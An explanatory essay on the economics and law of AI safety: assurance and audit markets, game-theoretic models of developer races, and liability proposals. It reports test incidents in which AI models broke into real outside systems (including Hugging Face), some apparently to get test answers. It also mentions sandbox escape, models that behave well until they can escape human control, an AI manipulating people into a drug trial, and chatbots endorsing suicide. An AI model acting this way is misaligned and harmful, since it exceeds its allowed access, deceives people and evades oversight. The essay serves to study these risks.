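Frontier Economics names four barriers that hold back the British market for AI assurance: assurance has positive externalities, buyers and sellers have unequal information, it is uncertain where AI is heading, and it is difficult to get companies to act together.

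Governments can create buyers by penalising companies that fail to guard against harm to outsiders. Supporters of safety start-ups add that a government can more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy. This is one of their better arguments, although it implies that the market depends on the law.

### When the tester causes the accident

Testing a dangerous model can harm outsiders. In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests that involved Irregular. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models were told during hacking exercises that their targets were simulated and had no connection to the internet. But a configuration error had left a connection open, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of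 the exercise.

The models entered the systems of three organisations, mostly by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic discovered this by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In OpenAI's case, the model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular.

Irregular said that Meta's model had not escaped from a sandbox, and said it was writing a paper on how to run such tests securely (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). An unnamed source told Gold that tests must become much more complex as models improve, which leaves more room for mistakes. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no part in the tests. A testing firm may therefore need outside pressure to take enough care, just as a developer does.

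### Who pays the auditor

Developers decide whether outsiders can examine their models and have a lot of control over the terms. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI until 2024, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. "They kind of write their own rules," he said of developers, as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

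An auditor has a reason to please the developer that pays it. Brundage and colleagues explain that paying the same fee whatever the auditor finds does not remove this conflict, because the auditor may still hope for more work. Even an unpaid assessor may soften its criticism to keep its access to future models. Confidential contracts make this hard for outsiders to detect.

Some independence rules for financial auditors treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the audit firm's fees. Firms that audit frontier AI developers would find it hard to stay below those limits because there are so few developers. A firm with five of them as its only clients, all paying the same fees, would get 20% of its income from each.

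A developer can also buy the company that makes the tests. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software helps large businesses find security flaws in AI models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). OpenAI planned to build the software into its platform for managing agents. Customers may find more flaws if testing comes with the platform, but those who use the software to check OpenAI's agents will rely on a tool that OpenAI controls.

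A company that needs a certificate to win a contract may also prefer a quick, cheap inspector, because it gets the contract whether or not the inspection was thorough. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* discusses Delve, a start-up that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a company's controls over security and privacy. A whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence and producing fraudulent reports for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of this account. The article describes such conduct as probably unusual, but notes that businesses often accept these reports without checking what the auditor examined.

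AI assurance may be more open to abuse because its standards are still developing. The UK government admits that the quality of the services is unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report that found as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm.

### Whether the tools and rules can be made to work

Tools that companies buy to handle ordinary failures could also help with severe ones. Software that stops an AI agent from opening a forbidden file may work whether the agent has made a mistake, obeyed a criminal or adopted a harmful goal of its own.

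It is uncertain how far this carries over. A tool that catches a clumsy attack may miss a capable model that is trying to hide its actions. Monitoring at a bank also doesn't cover models that a developer is still testing or using only internally, and Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessors usually cannot see how developers use AI internally. Some critics worry that fixing ordinary failures will make companies more willing to give AI more power, because visible mistakes now make them hesitate. Others doubt that this hesitation is strong enough to matter.

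Better audits would address some of the gaps. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with rough and very uncertain estimates of their cost:

| Level | How the auditor works | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the company's statements largely at face value | Gaps between documents and practice, or deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
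| 2 | Gathers direct evidence over several months | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Has full access and monitors the company for years | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Checks for deception even by a determined, well-funded company | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

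The best current audits reach only level 1. Money is not the main obstacle to a level 2 audit for a company that could afford Anthropic's settlement with authors. Level 3 would be very difficult today, and level 4 appears infeasible.

Rules on access could make auditors more independent. Under AEF-1, a new standard for AI evaluations, payment should not depend on the results, and evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and choose their own methods. Some developers have already given outsiders more access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has read the unredacted version of a safety document, so it could say publicly whether the published version had left out too much.

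Someone other than the developer could also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers, businesses that use AI in high-risk work, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. An insurer, for example, would want an accurate audit because it would have to pay for accidents. They do not recommend any one arrangement because there is little evidence on how well each works. Their proposal deserves some caution because several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI or could earn money from audits.

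A developer can still refuse a voluntary audit. If it agrees to one at level 2 and delays a release until the auditors finish, it may wait months while its competitors carry on.

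## The view that competition defeats safety

The view that competition defeats safety starts from the reward for speed. A developer that wants to test its models for longer must consider what its competitors will do in the meantime. Tsoy's model leaves this problem out, because no company in it gains anything by releasing its product first.

Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk, closer to the level that would be best for society. But a company that slows down suffers all the losses from its delay, while its competitors get part of the benefit. If every company reasons this way, all of them take more risk than they would like. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but each has a reason not to.

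### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate:

- *High trust*: each developer is confident that the others will cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: everyone gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- *Low exposure*: a developer loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- *Low advantage*: a developer gains little by refusing to cooperate when the others do.
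- *Shared downside*: everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to delay a release by three months for more testing. If both delay, each gains $30 million. A developer that delays alone loses $20 million, and one that releases on time while the other delays gains $25 million. If neither delays, neither gains or loses anything. A developer then does better by delaying only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will delay too. Changing any one of the payoffs can make that much trust unnecessary:

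| Factor | Change to the example | Confidence a developer needs before it delays |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80% |
| Shared upside | Each gains $45 million if both delay | 50% |
| Low exposure | A developer that delays alone loses only $5 million | 50% |
| Low advantage | A developer that releases while the other delays gains only $10 million | 50% |
| Shared downside | Each loses $15 million if neither delays | 50% |

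If releasing while the other delayed brought in more than $30 million, no amount of trust would be enough to make either developer delay. Each would do better by releasing, whether or not the other delayed, even though both would be better off if both delayed than if both released. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Askell and colleagues suggest that developers could work together on shared research problems and let outsiders oversee more of their work, which would give competitors better reason to trust one another. They also suggest that others could correct harmful misconceptions about AI development and reward companies that keep to high standards.

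A delay hurts a developer more when there is more to gain from being first. An early developer can keep its methods secret, win customers who would find it hard to switch later, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. Latecomers have advantages too, because they can build on the leader's research, know more about the market and face less uncertainty about regulation. Askell and colleagues cite studies that found the advantages of coming later often outweigh those of going first. They therefore describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which going first brings at least a moderate benefit.

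They also question whether the race has a finish line. Companies may keep competing to stay ahead, and in such a race a company with a very large lead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

### Safety research that helps competitors

Competition can also leave safety research underfunded. A discovery about how to control AI may protect every developer's models once it is public, but the company that made it pays the full cost. Suppose a research project costs $90 million and would save each of three developers $40 million in expected losses. The project is worth doing because it would save them $120 million together, but no developer would pay for it alone. Even if it cost only $30 million, each would rather wait for one of the others to do it.

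Competition can encourage safety research that improves a developer's own product. Because safety is often hard to separate from product quality, Trout expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident. Developers might even spend too much on safety research if it were more profitable than other research. Trout is concerned about forward-looking work on catastrophic risks, which frontier developers neglect because they have to keep up with competitors in the short term.

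Racing can make safety research less useful as well as scarcer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much of this research measures how dangerous a model is. Those measurements are much less useful to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when the result is bad. Faster development also leaves less time to use AI systems of a given ability for safety research before more powerful ones replace them.

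Safety research helps everyone, which could also be a reason to cooperate. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part. It should then be possible to design agreements under which each developer does better by joining, whatever the others do. In the example above, three developers that split the $90 million would each pay $30 million for a benefit of $40 million. They would still need a way to exclude or penalise a company that used the results without paying.

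### How the number of competitors changes the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, but it leaves less for safety and so makes a catastrophe more likely if the firm does reach it.

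When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Beyond that level, the risk is so high that achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

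When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. In a small field, firms also use some of the extra resources to make AGI safer, so the chance that it ends in catastrophe falls, while in a crowded field that chance rises. A likely reason is that firms in a small field expect winning to be worth something and want to protect it. Limits on computing power could therefore slow a race between a few firms but make it more likely to end in catastrophe.

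This account could also explain why the heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions of dollars on the race. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company could want every developer to slow down but be unwilling to slow down alone.

Adding competitors does not increase the danger in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that having two competitors can be the worst case. In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted one. In any stable outcome, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are stable. A player that loosens its restrictions improves its chance of winning but raises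 the risk for everyone, including itself. With more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, so players are less tempted to loosen their restrictions. The result holds when players value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe.

The two papers model recklessness differently. In Polborn's earlier model, players do not divide a budget between speed and safety, and an extra player raises the risk only if it is more reckless than the rest. AI developers in a race have limited money and computing power, and any of several companies' systems could cause an accident. The 2026 model fits those conditions better, though no data from an actual catastrophe was available for either model.

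*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each new level of capability, but a faster one has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

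| Labs | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, choosing one pace together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row shows the pace that would maximise the labs' joint payoff, ignoring losses to anyone else. Racing labs go much faster for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. Gan calculates that before accepting another month's delay, a racing lab would require a reduction in total danger 33 times as large as the labs would require if they decided together.

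These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the competition so that three labs would use half of their computing power for capability research. If the starting figure is 25% instead, a shared pace reduces the probability of catastrophe to about 4%. The gap between racing and cooperating is smaller in that case but still large.

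### Why a bigger catastrophe may deter nobody

One might expect developers to become more careful as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in some races they will not. Tan writes mainly about the United States and China, but the same calculation can apply to two companies. Both are close to deploying AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

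- *V* is the value of AGI if it turns out to be safe.
- *π* is the probability that it is safe.
- *D* is what each company loses in a catastrophe.
- *I* is what the leader spends to deploy.
- *S* is the share of the value that goes to the follower.

The leader can expect to receive:

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

The follower can expect to receive:

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A company wants to lead if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels out of the comparison. The company deploys once *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

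Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero. That requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*), a threshold that does rise with *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because companies there deploy even though they expect to lose from it.

Suppose that the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), that AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, that deployment costs $10 billion and that a catastrophe would cost each company $1,000 billion. The companies deploy once AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion, although deployment has a positive expected value only above $262.5 billion. If AGI is worth $100 billion, the leader can expect to lose $130 billion by deploying, but it deploys because it would expect to lose $200 billion as the follower. If a catastrophe cost twice as much, the companies would still deploy above $12.5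 billion, but deployment would have a positive expected value only above $512.5 billion.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive it is to start one. A company that holds off on deploying AGI has no such protection if its rival deploys.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race by itself. It might convince companies that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that changes *D*, which doesn't affect who wants to go first. A disaster would help if it led governments to change the payoffs.

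#### The belief that one's own AI is safer

The race gets worse if a company believes that it would handle AGI more safely than its rival. It then has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

*D* × (*π* for its own AGI − *π* for its rival's)

In the example, a company that gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 79% chance has a saviour premium of $10 billion. That equals the cost of deployment, so the company would deploy its AGI even if it were otherwise worth almost nothing. If the company gave its rival's AGI only a 70% chance, the premium would be $100 billion.

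On this view, a larger potential catastrophe gives companies more reason to hurry. Those that worry most about a disaster and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to race. Anthropic similarly argues that if it did not compete at the frontier, less careful developers would set the standard there. This may be a good reason for a company to compete if it really is safer, but two rivals can each believe they are the safer one when at most one of them is.

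#### Liability and a shared prize

Tan proposes two ways to change the calculation. One is a penalty that falls only on the leader, so that it does not cancel out. The penalty would have to be 2*D* to stop companies from deploying before it was in their joint interest, because a catastrophe costs the leader and the follower *D* each. In the example, 2*D* is $2,000 billion, and with that penalty companies would wait until AGI was worth $512.5 billion.

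No company could pay that much, and after a global catastrophe there might be no court to collect it. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not an accident follows. The 2*D* rule does not quite match this proposal, because Tan's formula charges the penalty only when AGI proves unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of $400 billion would have the same effect in the example. That is still huge, but smaller deposits would help a little. Tan thinks liability would work best for severe accidents that people survive.

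The rule also counts only the two players' losses. That makes some sense if the players are countries that together represent most of the people at risk. If they are companies, a penalty of 2*D* leaves out everyone else who would be hurt, so the right penalty would be much higher.

Tan's other proposal is to give the follower part of the prize. A company could promise in advance to share very large profits from AI, an idea known as a windfall clause. If the leader and the follower each got half, neither would gain anything by going first. A smaller share does much less than one might hope:

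| Arrangement | Value of AGI at which companies deploy |
|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | $12.5 billion |
| The follower gets 25% | $25 billion |
| The leader would owe $100 billion if its AGI proved unsafe | $37.5 billion |
| The follower gets 40% | $62.5 billion |
| The follower gets about 49% | $512.5 billion |
| The leader would owe $2,000 billion if its AGI proved unsafe | $512.5 billion |

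Companies would have to agree to split the prize almost equally before they knew who would win it, and a company that expected to win would have little reason to sign.

### What changes if a rival would wait

The catastrophe cancels out of Tan's comparison only because a company that waits can expect its rival to deploy just as soon and just as unsafely. If neither company deploys, neither loses anything, and that possibility changes the picture. These are the payoffs in the example at two different values of AGI:

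| What happens | Payoff if AGI is worth $100 billion | Payoff if AGI is worth $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The company deploys first | −$130 billion | $110 billion |
| The company waits and its rival deploys | −$200 billion | −$200 billion |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

At $100 billion, a company would wait if it was sure its rival would too. Each deploys only because it fears that the other will. Trust could stop this race without any change to the payoffs, so high trust is the most important of Askell and colleagues' five factors here. At $400 billion, trust is not enough, because a company would gain $110 billion by deploying even if its rival was willing to wait forever. The rival would lose $200 billion.

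The first case depends on how likely the rival is to deploy. With AGI worth $100 billion, a company should go first only if it thinks there is more than a 65% chance that its rival will otherwise do so. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, that threshold would rise to 82.5%. The size of the catastrophe therefore does deter companies that think their rivals might hold back. Even a company certain that its rival would deploy should wait if it thought that, with the extra time, the rival's AGI would have a better than 87% chance of being safe.

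*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about two countries. When the advantage of going first is greater than the perceived downside of rushing, both countries tend to rush. When the downside is greater, they may still rush, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Tan replies that this model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes the choice when the opponent is already accelerating. The distinction is fair, but determining whether real developers can still influence one another requires evidence about their behaviour, which neither model provides.

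In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race or keep pace with safety knowledge.

If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing works because a firm that pauses can expect its rival to catch up and then pause too, since the rival also wants to avoid the disaster. The threat of a future all-out race can also help deter both firms from racing ahead.

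Suppose that two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both slow down for safety, and that racing carries a constant risk of disaster. Slowing down is then better for the two firms together if the risk is more than 5% a year. Whether they cooperate also depends on how much one could gain by pulling ahead before the other responded.

That gain is larger when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can develop a more capable system internally before its rival sees it. Tan argues that a firm can safely wait if it has reliable evidence that its rival is far from deploying AGI, but that evidence that the rival is very close could set off a last-minute sprint. Monitoring would therefore work better if the companies had also agreed to share the prize.

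Restraint by one company can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if its rivals do not fully match it. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs slows to the pace that all three would choose together, the other two reduce their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is a large benefit, but only about a quarter of what the three labs would achieve by slowing down together. Gan also finds that when one lab slows slightly, it can make the others speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what the labs would be worth anyway.

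The models cannot show how far real companies would reciprocate. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to slow down and let safety work catch up, the heads of several competing companies soon voiced their support. Such statements are easy to make, and developers' past actions when caution threatened their market position are better evidence.

### How much the winner takes

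Tan's results also depend on the winner taking nearly everything. The market for AI has not worked that way so far. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic released Claude, but Anthropic still overtook it in sales to businesses that build on their models. When several companies share a market, the incentive to go first depends on how much more the leader gets than each of the others. If one company in Tan's example got 40% of the value and three others got 20% each, AGI would have to be worth $62.5 billion before a company wanted to go first, compared with $12.5 billion if the winner took everything.

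Gan's results support the same conclusion. In the basic version of the model, a lab with a one-year lead over two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. If an early lead counted for half as much, the labs would use only 8% of their computing power for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%.

When going first brings little advantage, companies may even release too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a product now or test it first. A firm that releases an unsafe product can withdraw it but pays for part of the harm. Each firm is therefore tempted to wait and learn from the other's release. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms move from releasing too early to releasing too late, judged by their joint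 profit. Once the risk is high enough, both test first, which is also best for their joint profit. Danger deters them from releasing because a firm that waits does not pay for its rival's accident, but waiting would not protect a firm from a catastrophe that destroyed both.

Choi and colleagues also find that firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar. A head start is valuable only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, and similar products are more likely to be safe or unsafe together. Frontier developers build their models in much the same way, which is a reason to expect them to race more than companies with very different products.

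A lead could also become harder to overcome than it has been. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, and customers who have built their work around one AI agent find it hard to switch. Choi and colleagues add that a developer with the best AI for programming can use it to build the next model faster. If that advantage grows, a company that falls a few months behind may have less chance of catching up than Anthropic had, and more reason to skip tests that would delay it.

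## The view that developers must be made to pay for the harm they cause

A developer has less reason to skip a test if it expects to pay for the accident the test would have prevented. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, makes the company responsible for an accident bear a larger share of its cost. A developer that rejects a worthwhile safeguard because it would bear only a tenth of the loss would buy it if victims could recover their full losses. No official would have to require the safeguard or even know it existed.

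Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants liability to be the main tool of AI policy. Weil (2024) responds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* to three scholars who would use tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. He thinks liability deals more directly with the central problem, which is that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of AI while other people bear most of the risk.

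### Negligence and strict liability

An American harmed by an AI system usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts tend to interpret "reasonable care" narrowly. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. A court would likewise ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have built such a poorly understood model.

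Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, because both remain dangerous even when people take precautions. Weil argues that frontier AI belongs in the same category.

Suppose a new model would earn a developer $250 million a year. The usual safeguards cost $20 million and leave an expected $300 million of harm to outsiders. A new precaution would cost another $100 million and reduce the expected harm to $100 million. If courts accept the usual safeguards as reasonable care, the developer can expect these yearly profits:

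| Precautions | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Usual safeguards only | $230 million | −$70 million |
| Usual safeguards and the new precaution | $130 million | $30 million |

Under negligence, the developer skips the new precaution, whereas under strict liability it either takes the precaution or keeps the model off the market. Negligence would produce the same result if the court were perfectly informed, because the court would find the developer negligent for not spending $100 million to prevent $200 million of harm. But the victim would have to show what the developer should have done, in a field where experts disagree and the developer holds most of the evidence.

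The law could also treat an AI agent like an employee, whose employer pays for wrongs committed on the job. Weil gives the example of a nightclub that is liable if its bouncer is too rough at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have been liable for the attack on Hugging Face, because the models were pursuing the task OpenAI had set them. It would probably not have been liable if a model had been pursuing a goal of its own, though such a model could be far more dangerous.

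### Damage too large to pay for

Even strict liability works only if the developer can pay. Suppose a firm worth $1.75 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage. It can pay at most 35% of that. A precaution that cuts the risk of the accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $5 billion to society and at most $1.75 billion to the firm. If the precaution costs $3 billion, the firm will not take it.

The firm has even less reason to limit the damage from an accident. A shutdown system that reduced the damage from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save society $3 trillion, but the firm would go bankrupt either way and so would gain nothing from installing it.

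Smaller companies become judgment-proof at lower levels of damages. A start-up worth $10 billion would save at most $10 million by taking the precaution that is worth $5 billion to society. In a race, the developers with the least to lose may therefore be the least careful, and a lawsuit after the accident cannot change that. Compulsory insurance would help, though some losses would exceed any policy.

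### Charging for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could compensate the victims. He would make developers pay for that risk earlier, in smaller cases that reveal it. When an AI system causes modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would award the victim ordinary compensation plus punitive damages, an extra sum based on the risk too large to insure.

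Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Those people can sue for their injuries. But the case also shows that the system will deceive people to complete a task, and such deception could do much more damage in another setting.

Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $10 billion a year. If the developer can also expect five smaller incidents a year that reveal the same danger, each should carry an extra $2 billion. In general:

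extra damages per incident = (yearly chance of catastrophe × size of the loss) / expected incidents per year

The developer now expects to pay $10 billion a year for a risk that it could otherwise have largely ignored. A precaution that halved both the risk of catastrophe and the number of incidents would save the developer $5 billion a year, which is also what the lower risk of catastrophe is worth to society.

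The method needs many warnings for each catastrophe, and in this example there are 2,500. If there were only ten, the damages for each would have to be $500 billion, which would bankrupt almost any company. Weil calculates that with 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a loss up to 1,000 times the largest that a developer could insure. With ten warnings, they could cover a loss only up to ten times that insurable maximum.

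### Whether courts could make this work

A court would first have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. An estimate ten times too low would cut the extra award in the example from $2 billion to $200 million, and the developer would again take too little care. An estimate ten times too high would raise the award to $20 billion, and the developer might abandon a useful product. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the estimate would be. Weil thinks courts should consider punitive damages in such a case, but he concedes that the risk may have been small because the models were only trying to get the answers to a test. Others might reply that models able to escape a sandbox could have attacked a power grid instead.

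American law would also be an obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that such damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. A victim with $10 million in losses could therefore expect less than $100 million in punitive damages, far below the $2 billion in the example.

Warning incidents may also be rare for the most dangerous systems. Weil points out that a model that understands its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Developers could also make warnings rarer without making a catastrophe less likely. If the developer in the example prevented four of the five yearly incidents in this way, its expected bill would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion unless courts noticed and raised the award. Weil acknowledges this danger, and would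 allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That condition is sensible, but judges would need to know which precautions work against which dangers.

A more basic objection is that no one can sue after an existential catastrophe. Ordinary liability would not deter a developer from risking one, because deterrence depends on what the developer expects to pay when it chooses its safeguards, and it knows that no court would be left to make it pay. Weil's proposal is much less vulnerable to this objection because the developer would pay for near misses while courts still existed, but it depends on near misses happening and on someone suing over them. Tan's deposit, which a developer would forfeit for deploying without a safety certificate, avoids that problem but needs an authority to issue the certificates.

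Other problems are beyond the reach of lawsuits altogether. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, lists several:

- Developers would still spend too little on safety research that helps everyone.
- A company that publishes technical details might help its competitors catch up and so speed up the race, but nobody could sue it for the resulting accidents.
- Developers might move to countries with weaker laws.
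- Governments that build or use AI have legal protection from many lawsuits and respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

### Lawsuits against AI companies

Most lawsuits over chatbots concern harm to their users. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave people information about how to harm themselves. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI blamed the suicide of one user, 16-year-old Adam Raine, on his "misuse" of ChatGPT. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

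Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, and its partner Google have settled two suits over teenagers' suicides. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* notes that the companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability. Such settlements may compensate a family, but they set no precedent, and other developers cannot tell how much a similar failure would cost them. Public verdicts can also be too small to change much. A California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her mental health as a child. Instagram's owner, Meta, earned more than that in an hour in 2025. But thousands of similar claims are pending, and together they could cost a great deal.

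Several suits will test whether developers must pay for harm to third parties. Relatives of people shot at Florida State University in 2025 say that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of these cases, arguing that a chatbot is not a product and that the company is not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, say that OpenAI's public relations officials overruled safety staff who wanted to report the attacker's account to the authorities. The company disputes this (OPB, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). It also denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

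Even a court that rejects these defences will have to decide whether the chatbot caused the harm. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, John Wihbey, a media scholar at Northeastern University, says causation is hard to prove. He would be surprised if the suits transformed the industry as the tobacco settlements did.

State governments have more money and staff for lawsuits than most victims do. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Florida had done so in June. In the October suits, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, though Iowa also sued over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California followed in November with a suit over the Hugging Face attack. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable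 because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest significantly more in its ability to stop misbehaving models.

Weil's proposal relies on incidents like this one, but the victim, Hugging Face, chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that his company of 200 people had neither the money nor the time, according to Boursorama's *Incident OpenAI*. He also called OpenAI a good partner. The prospect of large punitive damages would attract lawyers willing to work for a share of the award, but a victim that depended on the developer might still decide not to sue. The public interest group that did sue wants the court to prevent a repeat of the attack. OpenAI says that case has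 no merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

The next victim of such an attack may find negligence easier to prove. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned in an AFP report published by Khaleej Times that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but later defendants could not.

### New rules in Europe and proposals in the United States

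The European Union is about to make some of these claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, recognised psychological harm or damage to their personal property will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was at fault. A court can presume defect or causation if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

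The directive has large gaps for the risks discussed here. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. It also does not cover a model still in testing, because the model has not reached the market. In many cases a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A second directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped victims get evidence and prove causation in cases that depend on fault. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, which left those cases to each country's own law.

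Several American proposals would widen liability:

- Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make the developer pay, however careful it was, if its AI did something that would be a legal wrong for a person and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model had intended it or been negligent. Weil supports this principle.
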